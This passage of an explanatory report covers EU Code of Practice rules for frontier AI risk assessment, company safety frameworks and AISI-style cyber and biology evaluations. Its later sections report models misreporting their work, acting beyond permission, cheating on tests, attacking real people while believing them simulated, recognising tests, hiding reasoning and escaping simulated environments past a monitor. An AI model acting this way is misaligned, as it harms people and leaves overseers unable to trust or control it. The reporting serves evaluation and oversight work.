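which is above the eight-hour tier, although the raw score was less than half of it. With a margin for weak elicitation alone, the result would be 4.5 hours and the model would stay below the tier. The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate", so two careful companies with the same test result could reach opposite conclusions.

The company may proceed only if it finds each risk, and all of them together, acceptable. A model that reaches a risk tier can still be released, because the protections attached to that tier may reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If a risk is unacceptable or soon will be, the company has to hold the model back or restrict it, add safeguards or better protection against theft, and repeat the assessment. The rule covers developing and using a model as well as selling it, so a company that followed it strictly might have to stop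 training an unreleased model.

### How companies word their tiers

Companies wrote documents of this kind before the Code existed. The first came out in September 2023, and twelve companies had published one by the time of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of them. Companies revise the documents often, so it matters which version one reads. The versions that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published in the first half of 2025 drew the lines as follows:

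| Document | Biological tier | Cyber tier | What the tier triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), "High" level | Helps people with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the finding and exploiting of significant flaws | Adequate safeguards before release and stronger security for the weights |
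| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025) | Gives a poorly resourced attacker substantially more ability to cause mass casualties | Cuts the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more | A recommended level of security, and an internal review of the safety argument before general release |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background make and use CBRN weapons | No formal tier | A fixed set of safeguards against misuse and theft |

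The three biological tiers are similar in substance, since each concerns helping a non-expert. The cyber tiers differ much more. OpenAI's depends on what a model can do without people, while Google's depends on how much money the model saves an attacker, so a model could reach only one of them. Anthropic, which later developed Mythos, had no formal cyber tier in that version.

Words such as "significantly" and "substantially" are too vague for testers to determine when a model has exceeded a threshold. Amazon tried to make its CBRN threshold precise enough to test in a pre-release trial. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) define a non-expert in biology as someone who has passed at least one relevant college course but has not finished a degree in the field. They limited the trial to scenarios with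 at least 100 casualties and measured uplift against what people can achieve with a search engine and other public tools.

Participants then wrote attack plans on paper. One group had only the internet, another had the model from the start, and a third planned without the model on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The design separates help with writing a plan from help with improving one, since a model might be poor at writing plans but good at improving them.

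Experts sometimes rated the model's instructions as highly as those of a specialist teacher, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement in people's plans only for radiological weapons. A company would therefore have found cause for concern in several fields if its threshold was the quality of the instructions, but in only one if its threshold was the improvement in plans. Amazon deserves credit for stating its criteria, because few companies make such comparisons possible. Gupta and colleagues cite an earlier review that found no model report that met a standard set of criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests.

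### What the Model Report contains

Once the company has decided to release a model, it must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report. The report begins with a description of the model, how the company built it and how people are likely to use it. This description includes a specification of how the company intends the model to behave, including the topics it should refuse to help with and the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. The specification must state which principle takes priority when two conflict. GovAI gives the example of a model that should be honest but should also withhold dangerous information.

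The company must then explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins it used, and describe how it made the decision. It must also name foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. These conditions may be the most useful part of the report for a regulator. For example, if a company writes that a model is safe because no outsider has defeated its filters, it must reassess the model once an outsider does.

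The longest part of the report documents the risk assessment. The company must provide all test results relevant to the risks and explain how it ran and scored each test. For every relevant test, it must include at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs, so that it cannot show only flattering ones. It must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk from the fully elicited model. If the difference is large, the case for release depends on the safeguards, and the AI Office should examine those most closely.

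In the same part, the company describes its safeguards and its protection against theft, and outlines its plans for developing the model over the next six months. It attaches any reports by outside testers and security reviewers, or explains why no outsider tested the model. It also reports anything about the model that changes risks more widely, such as a new training method that makes powerful models much cheaper, or reasoning that has become harder for people to read.

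Smaller companies may give less detail. The public usually gets only a summary, and the company may leave out of it trade secrets and anything that would help someone defeat the safeguards.

### A model's calendar

Suppose that a company which has signed the Code is about to train a model in January 2027 and wants to release it in the EU on 28 June. Its calendar might look like this:

| Date in 2027 | What happens | Rule behind it |
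|---|---|---|
| 4 January | The company notifies the Commission that the model will cross the compute threshold | Two weeks at most after the company knows |
| 1 February | Last day to approve the Framework | Four weeks after the notice, and at least two weeks before release |
| 8 February | The AI Office has the Framework | Five business days after approval |
| 24 May to 18 June | Testers carry out the full evaluation | About 20 business days |
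| 21 to 25 June | The company estimates the risks, compares them with its tiers and decides | Before release |
| 28 June | Release, and the Model Report is due | By the time the model goes on the market |
| 19 July | Last day for a delayed report | 15 business days after release |
| 28 December | The company updates the report | At least every six months for its most capable models |

The Framework is due four weeks after the developer notifies the Commission or two weeks before release, whichever comes first. If a developer notifies the Commission on 4 January and releases the model on 28 June, the Framework is due on 1 February rather than 14 June. The two-week limit sets the deadline only when a developer releases a model less than six weeks after notifying the Commission. Most large developers already have a Framework and need only keep it up to date.

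The 20 business days are guidance. The Code calls at least that long "appropriate" for most risks and test methods, and testers may need longer if a method is new. Schedules are often tight at this stage because the version of the model that the company plans to sell may be ready only a few weeks before launch.

If the tests ended on 18 June and showed an unacceptable cyber risk, the company could not release the model on 28 June. It would need four weeks to build new filters, two weeks to test them and another week to decide, which would move the release to 9 August. The company would not have to repeat its biological tests if their results were still valid.

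A company can also release the model on time and deliver the full report up to 15 business days later, if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. In the meantime, the company has to send an interim report with its reasons for going ahead and any wider changes to the risk landscape, but this report need not include the test results. In the example, the AI Office could receive the company's conclusion on 28 June and the evidence on 19 July, when people in the EU would already be using the model.

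Even without a delay, the Code lets the company deliver the report on the day of release and launch the model without waiting for the AI Office's response or approval. If the AI Office finds the report's justification weak, it has to act against a model that is already on the market. It can still learn a good deal before the release, since it will have had the Framework for months and may be in regular contact with the company.

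### The exemption for similar models

A developer that releases a smaller or slightly changed version of an existing model can avoid some of this work if the new model is "similarly safe or safer". In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos of SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, gives the example of a developer releasing Opus, Sonnet and Haiku (Anthropic's large, medium and small models) together. If the developer shows that Opus is safe and protects Sonnet in a similar way, it can reuse much of the same case for Sonnet.

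The new model has to meet several conditions. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the model to cause the harm in question. The model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from small differences that do not materially raise the risk. The company must also not know of any other difference that would make the new model more dangerous. The company applies these conditions to each risk separately, so a model could meet them for biological risk and still need a full cyber assessment because its programming has improved.

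A model that qualifies for the exemption on a given risk does not need outside testers for that risk. If it qualifies on every risk, the company also does not have to update its Model Report every six months. The company still has to submit a Model Report that explains why the exemption applies.

The exemption could weaken the system if companies used it for one model after another, each slightly more capable than the last. The Code limits this by requiring most reference models to have gone through the full assessment. Models that were on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can serve as references without that assessment, as long as there are no reasonable grounds to believe their risks are unacceptable. This exception made sense when the Code was new, because otherwise there would have been no reference models. The exception matters less each year because those older models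 are weaker than the new ones companies want to release.

### Who decides inside the company

The people who assess a model usually work for the company that wants to sell it. The Code therefore requires signatories to divide responsibility for risk among oversight, management, monitoring and assurance. Signatories can meet this requirement by having the executives in charge of research or products manage the risks that their work creates, while another executive who has no responsibility for research or products, such as a chief risk officer, monitors how they do so. A board committee oversees them all, and an internal auditor checks on the board's behalf that the system works.

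The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and must encourage employees to challenge decisions. According to the Code, signs of a healthy culture include staff saying in anonymous surveys that they feel able to raise concerns, and no retaliation against anyone who reports risks to the authorities. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) finds that the division of responsibility is the part of the commitment that most needs clarification, and offers companies a checklist.

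### The release that OpenAI cancelled

In September 2026, after an internal review, OpenAI stopped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had become worse in two respects and was not reliable enough to release. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the decision, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

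The case is good evidence that an internal review can override commercial plans, because the company gave up a more capable product only weeks before its launch. Zeff calls the case rare. Jain's reasons concerned the model's behavior, not its ability to hack or help build weapons. The model might have passed a review that only compared capabilities with cyber and biological tiers. The Code allows but does not require companies to include a model's tendencies in their tiers, though they must consider those tendencies when they assess loss of control.

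The case also shows a gap in what companies must report to the AI Office. The Model Report is due when a model goes on the market, so a company that cancels a release may never have to write one. The Office would then receive reports only on models that passed and might hear of the failures from the press. A company that cancels a release must still decide whether staff may keep using the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes internal use as a separate stage, with its own alignment tests and close monitoring.

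### How outsiders grade the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a SaferAI study, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, three times the median.

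The low scores come partly from vague language. All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Most did not firmly commit to major steps such as pausing development, using phrases like "may consider", and did not make clear who had the final say. Protections against loss of control were especially weak, and companies often described research they hoped to do rather than measures they would take. Internal checks were also weak, a problem the Code's rules on responsibility are meant to address. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

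The grades should be read with caution because they measure what companies promised in writing, so a careless company could score well while a careful one with a brief document would score badly. The criteria also follow a risk management method that SaferAI's researchers had proposed, and companies that disagree with the method would score low. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a young field. Their finding about vague promises is more reliable than the exact percentages, because anyone can check the wording. It also matters more for regulation, since the AI Office cannot easily show that a company broke a promise to "consider" something.

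### Whether companies should set their own limits

The main objection to this system is that a company decides how much risk is acceptable and then reports that its model is within the limit. The Code requires the company to justify its risk tiers, but Martino Lena points out that it still has wide discretion over what counts as adequate justification. She argues that many of these decisions are value judgements that look like technical ones, and that outsiders need to recognise them as such before they can contest them.

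She takes two of her examples from OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the cancelled model. The model sometimes refused dangerous tasks during tests of its abilities. OpenAI counted these refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the tasks, because it preferred to overestimate the model's ability rather than miss a danger. Another company could count refusals as failures and report lower scores for an identical model. OpenAI also found that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. It released the model anyway, relying mainly on the model's alignment, and said it would not accept any further loss of monitorability, although no test can determine how much loss is too much.

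Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points in a model's development at which such judgements are unavoidable. Companies would have to state what they decided at each point and on what principle. The AI Office could then compare the companies' answers, notice when one company regularly differs from the others, and ask why. She does not want the office to set fixed standards, because the technology changes too fast.

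The Code already requires signatories to keep a record of the key decisions in their risk assessments and to show it to the AI Office on request. But each company chooses which decisions count as key, so two companies' records may have little in common. A shared list of key decisions would solve that problem with little extra work. The AI Office could not use the list to determine which choices are wrong, and companies could learn to give the same safe-sounding answer for every decision. But companies would find it much harder to hide an unusual choice, such as counting refusals as failures, in a long technical report.

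Leaving the limits to developers also has serious arguments in its favor. They know their models best and can change a tier in weeks, while a legal standard could be out of date before it took effect. Regulators also lack a good number to set as a legal limit. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* notes that the absolute risk of a catastrophe is difficult to quantify, because such events are rare and depend on circumstances. A precise legal limit could give a false sense of certainty and encourage companies to aim for a score just below it.

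Some companies deal with this difficulty by comparing a new model with those already on the market, which is easier than estimating its risk from scratch. Stelling and colleagues warn that every company's standards could slip together as a result. If each new release is allowed to be 10% riskier than the riskiest model already available, the accepted risk can more than double after eight releases (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14), although each step is small. The Code's exemption for similar models is stricter. It lets a company use a competitor's model as its reference only if the company has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the model's weights, which rules out most closed models.

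The argument that developers need flexibility is strongest for the details of tests and weakest for deciding how much danger the public should bear. Developers have no special expertise in that decision, and they profit from allowing more danger. OpenAI no longer defends complete discretion for developers. In September 2026 it asked the US Congress for mandatory rules based on what models can do, including independent assessment and evaluations that a model would have to pass before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). A company that loses money by holding back a model has good reason to want its competitors bound by the same rule.

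## Tests by government institutes and independent evaluators

A developer profits when its own assessment finds a model safe enough to sell, so regulators also look to outside testers. These include Britain's AISI, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and private evaluators such as METR and Irregular.

The British government founded the AI Security Institute (AISI), which is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, in 2023. AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. Its report on the trends it found provides data for decision makers but no policy recommendations, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

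Developers give AISI access voluntarily, and Anthropic left the institute out of pre-release testing for the first time with Mythos 5.1, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, and Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. AISI did test a pre-release version of the next model, Mythos 5.2, and included it in its December results.

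### One test from start to finish

In November 2026 AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI was about to release. The institute used a cyber range, a simulated network on which a model can attempt attacks without touching real systems. This range, called Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI had spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the range's defences.

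AISI tested a pre-release version of the model, supplied by OpenAI, from 10 to 13 November with its cyber safeguards switched off (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Refusals were therefore less likely to lower the score, and the version resembled what an attacker would have after stealing the model or defeating its filters. However, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that the results do not reflect how the model performs in public use.

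The model started on a computer connected to the network but had no login details for it. AISI told it only to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research division, so it had to work out where to begin. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. Twelve runs of that length would take almost eight days one after another. To fit them into four days, testers would have had to run several at once, which requires enough computing power as well as access to the model.

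The next step is elicitation, and it is hard to know when it is complete. Testers can give a model more computing time, better tools or clearer instructions, or train it further for the task. They can also improve its scaffolding, the software that lets a model run commands and keep track of its work. AISI acknowledged that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a person steering the model could have improved the results, so in this respect the test gives a lower bound on the model's ability.

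A run counted as a success only if the model reached the objective. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, one of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

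AISI published a summary and a technical report on 1 December, about two weeks after OpenAI launched the model. At launch, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, the level above "High" in its framework. OpenAI assigns this rating if a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets given only a general goal. AISI judged that its results supported the rating, and Zero Energy is closest to the second criterion. The public therefore got an independent check of the rating only after the model was on sale, but the AI Office should see such evidence sooner, in the Model Report, if the developer follows the Code.

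### Hacking exercises and simulated networks

Most testing of hacking ability begins with smaller exercises than Zero Energy. In a capture-the-flag exercise, testers hide a "flag", a sequence of letters and numbers, in a computer system, and the model has to exploit a weakness to find it. The exercises are quick to score because testers only have to check whether the model produced the right sequence. AISI sorts the exercises into four levels, from tasks for people with some technical background to tasks for experts. Each exercise measures one or a few skills in isolation.

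A real attack requires many steps across several computers, and an early mistake can ruin the rest. Cyber ranges test whether a model can sustain such an operation. Their difficulty depends on their design. In AISI's early ranges, the designers planted a route to the goal, but in Zero Energy they planted none and followed many recommended defensive practices.

Neither method shows whether a model can find unknown flaws in products that people actually use. Irregular tests this with FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware. It also uses CyScenarioBench, which requires a model to plan a complete attack and recover from setbacks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

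| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench, average | 27% | 59% |

GPT-5.6 Sol never completed Zero Energy but succeeded at some of Irregular's challenges. A range with a single final objective can therefore hide partial ability, and a jump from complete failure to complete success can exaggerate how much better the new model is. GPT-5.6 Sol also did slightly better on challenges labeled "Hard" than on those labeled "Easy", so tasks that are difficult for people may not be difficult for a model.

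### The evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, the model that alarmed European authorities in April 2026, was also the first to complete one of AISI's ranges. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes tests using both capture-the-flag exercises and longer simulated attacks. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of attempts on expert-level exercises. No model could complete any exercise at that level before April 2025. AISI averaged the results over five runs and allowed up to 50 million tokens in each.

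The main range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from gathering information to taking over the whole network. AISI estimated that people would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never completed the attack.

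The averages cover all ten attempts, including the seven that fell short, so they reflect partial progress that the number of complete takeovers leaves out. Partial progress matters because an attacker who stops at step 22 may already have reached valuable data without controlling the network.

Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control equipment. The model got stuck on the ordinary office systems that came first, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking the control equipment.

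AISI gave each attempt a budget of 100 million tokens, and the model was still making progress near that limit. A larger budget would probably have let it complete the takeover more often. But the ranges made the task easier than a real attack. No one was defending the network, it lacked common defensive software, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI had also given the model access to the network and told it to attack. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access, but could not tell whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

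That conclusion is narrower than much of the alarm in April, yet it still covers many organisations, given how many have neglected basic protection.

### What ten attempts can establish

Three successes in ten attempts do not mean that the model succeeds 30% of the time. Say that its true rate of success is *p* and that the attempts are independent. The chance of exactly *k* successes in ten attempts is

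C(10, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of ten. For *p* = 0.3 and *k* = 3, this gives 120 × 0.027 × 0.082 ≈ 0.27. Even if the true rate were exactly 30%, only about a quarter of such tests would produce three successes.

To find the plausible range, one can ask which true rates would make the observed result very surprising. If the rate were about 7%, three or more successes would occur in only 2.5% of tests. If it were about 65%, three or fewer would occur in only 2.5%. Statisticians call the range between these values a 95% confidence interval. Applied to AISI's results, the same calculation gives:

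| Model and range | Successes | Compatible true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

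AISI received a newer version of Mythos Preview soon after its first evaluation. The newer version solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for the earlier version. If the two versions were equally capable, nine successes would still split at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower three times, which is better evidence of an improvement because no model had completed it before.

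AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* concludes from the re-test that a model's abilities can change noticeably between versions that share a name. An evaluation before release is therefore most useful when testers get the version the developer intends to sell, or one very close to it.

Weeks later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the first version of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that it was the second model to complete that range. Ten attempts per model were too few for AISI to establish that either was better, but the result showed that this ability was no longer limited to one company's models.

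The uncertainty matters less for deciding whether a model is dangerous than for ranking it. Attackers can keep trying. If a model succeeds 7% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts is

1 − 0.93²⁰ ≈ 77%.

A regulator could therefore treat the first version of Mythos Preview as a threat to weakly defended networks without knowing whether its true rate was 7% or 65%. Testers need more runs for finer comparisons, and AISI has released optstop, a tool that runs each test only until its estimate is precise enough.

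### How quickly the tests become too easy

AISI also estimates how long a task can be before a model stops completing it reliably. It measures or estimates the time a human expert would need for each exercise in a set, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For example, the result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

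In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of task the best models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut this estimate to 4.7 months. Task length would multiply by about 2.8 in a year at the first rate and by about 5.9 at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

It is hard to determine how far they exceeded them, because only six exercises took an expert eight hours or more, and the longest took twelve. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit. AISI had also timed human experts on just over a third of its exercises, with especially few timings for the longest ones. The direction is still clear, because leaving out any single earlier model changes the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR found a similar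 pace for software tasks.

Keeping the token limit fixed makes results comparable from year to year but understates what models can do, especially recent ones, which benefit most from higher limits. Testers therefore need a higher limit to assess how dangerous a model is.

In 2026, AISI found that the best open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. In a joint test, AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from China, trailed the leading American closed models. Test results for closed models therefore give defenders some warning of the capabilities that freely downloadable models may soon have.

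### Measuring uplift in biology

In biology, testers must find out what a person could do with a model's help, which makes the tests slower and less certain. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) distinguishes three main methods: automated assessments, expert red-teaming (in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model) and uplift trials with human participants.

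Automated tests are the cheapest to run. AISI has private sets of questions on general knowledge, experimental design and laboratory techniques. People with doctorates in biology answer roughly 40 to 50% of the biology questions correctly. A model first outscored them in 2024, and later models score far higher than they do.

Exam scores do not measure uplift, so researchers also compare two randomly chosen groups, one with only the internet and one with the model as well. Amazon's 2026 trial used written plans, which are much safer to study than laboratory work but cannot show whether participants had the manual skill to carry them out.

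Uplift trials also need many participants. Suppose that 8 of 40 people succeed with the internet alone and 14 of 40 with the model. The success rate rises from 20% to 35%, an uplift of 15 percentage points. The usual 95% interval for the difference is

0.15 ± 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 40 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 40) ≈ 0.15 ± 0.19.

The true effect could be anything from a slight hindrance to an increase of 34 points. The researchers would need four times as many people to halve this uncertainty. A trial of that size can take longer than the few weeks between finishing a model and launching it, so a developer may have to rely on a trial with an earlier version.

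The choice of participants affects the result as much as their number, because uplift depends on what a participant lacked beforehand. Zhang argues that developers often leave their assumptions about the attacker vague, and proposes that they specify six things before a test: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. This would make trials by different companies easier to compare.

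Even careful tests are better at finding danger than at ruling it out. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show a system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That month Anthropic acknowledged that, despite extensive tests, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction. A low score still has some value, because when skilled testers with a generous budget fail to get dangerous help from a model, a less skilled attacker is less likely to succeed. It remains uncertain whether people with better methods or more time than the testers had could do so.

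### What the EU's Code requires of outside tests

Companies that have signed the Code of Practice must have independent outsiders test their models as well as testing them internally. The rule applies to each systemic risk separately, so an outside cyber test does not make up for a missing biological one. The Code sets out what testers should receive (Appendix 3.4) and who counts as qualified (Appendix 3.5).

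Testers should get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Where appropriate, they should also see the reasoning the model writes before it answers and its internal numerical activity. They need the standing instructions the company gives the model, relevant training data and past test results. The company must provide enough computing power for long and repeated runs, as well as engineers who can tell a software bug or a refusal from a real lack of ability. It must not store or analyse outside testers' questions or the model's answers without the testers' express permission, because it could learn what is in a test and prepare later models for it.

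AISI had four days to test GPT-6.2 Astra, while the Code's guideline is at least 20 business days. The comparison is slightly unfair, since the guideline includes time to design and debug a test and AISI had built its range in advance. But four days leaves little time to investigate a surprising result, because a serious follow-up may take another round of long runs.

An outside evaluator needs significant expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and adequate security, and must agree to keep trade secrets confidential if it needs access to them. Security is important because the evaluator may be handling a version of the model that refuses almost nothing. During AISI's tests in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who were not involved.

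Unless the exemption for similar models applies, a company may go ahead without outside testers only if it searched for them early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

This exception is reasonable while few organisations can do this work, but it gives companies some discretion to decide that no available evaluator is good enough. The European Commission plans to limit that discretion by proposing criteria for third-party evaluators under the Code. It also noted in its July 2026 Action Plan that most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU.

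The European Commission will launch a call for a European evaluation capacity, planned for 2027, which must cover cybersecurity and may also warn of risks in fields such as biotechnology. Developers could choose it as their outside evaluator, and its findings would help the AI Office supervise them. It would not certify models, so a good result would not prove that a developer had complied with the law. The plan would give Europe expertise that it lacked when Anthropic announced Mythos, although a new institute will need time to build tests as demanding as AISI's. ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre are also to develop a separate platform for testing how useful models are to defenders.

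### Networks that nobody defends

Zero Energy was AISI's response to criticism that its earlier ranges were too easy, but it was still easier than a real company's network in some respects. It had automated protection on individual computers but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. One Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the systems lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. A network configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

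Real networks are usually larger and messier than Zero Energy, and most organisations rely on cloud services that it does not include. These differences could make an attack harder or easier, since cloud providers often add protections while old and forgotten systems add weaknesses. The most important limitation is that Zero Energy has no security team. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra lasted more than 15 hours, which would give an alert team time to notice it, but many smaller organisations have nobody watching their networks overnight.

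By December, AISI had published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, so the range cannot yet be used to compare them with Anthropic's. AISI expects to test other developers' models on it.

### Models that cheat

A model can also score well without having the ability that the test measures. AISI defines cheating as reaching the goal through a shortcut that is against the rules or outside the task. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined for cheating attempted it at least some of the time. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems that were not part of the exercise. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often than weaker ones, which suggests that the details of training matter more than ability alone.

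Asking the model afterwards is not a reliable check, because models did not consistently report what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI avoids calling this deception because a model may have misunderstood the rules, but the effect on the score is the same either way.

AISI's staff review the records of runs by hand before the institute publishes a result, and to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated its published scores. The review takes time, particularly for attacks that last many hours, and the institute warns that pressure to deliver results quickly may make it difficult. These checks matter because cheating can significantly affect an evaluation, as it did in METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol.

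### Models that recognise a test

Testers also examine how a model behaves when no one has asked it to do harm. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI gave it ordinary cyber exercises in which other AI models simulated everything it interacted with, so it could not harm anyone. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked targets outside the exercise more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did. AISI had switched off the classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests and actions, to see what the model would attempt on its own.

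Such a test is harder to interpret if the model can tell that it is in a simulation, and this is difficult to hide. In April 2026, AISI placed an open-source AI agent in a closed environment and tried to conceal where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of AISI's recent research schedule.

After the July incident, researchers at AISI recreated the original exercise to find out why Mythos 5 had attacked real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.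 They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because a model that wrongly believes its targets are simulated can do as much damage as one that knows they are real.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the recreated exercise, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. Developers may have trained the newer models better, or they may have recognised that they were being evaluated.

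### Models are becoming harder to monitor

Testers decide between such explanations by reading the reasoning that a model writes while it works. This reasoning can reveal that the model suspects a test, plans to cheat or is deliberately underperforming. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 interviews with experts to examine how people's ability to oversee models might decline. By December the institute had evidence of such a decline. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than expected.

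Models now need to write down less of their reasoning. AISI gave them mathematics problems without letting them show any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Evaluators can learn less from a model's written reasoning when it can work out more without writing it down.

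Recent models are also better at following instructions to leave particular content out of their reasoning, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only whether models can do this when instructed, and gave no figure for how often they do it in ordinary use.

In a third experiment, AISI told models to break out of simulated closed environments while a monitoring program watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest environment, Mythos 5.2 got out unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and it refused to take part in 64% of the runs. Counting the refusals, it got out unnoticed in about

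0.36 × 0.45 ≈ 16%

of all runs. The lower figure describes how often the model escaped in the test as a whole, while the higher one better describes its ability once it tries. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complex actions.

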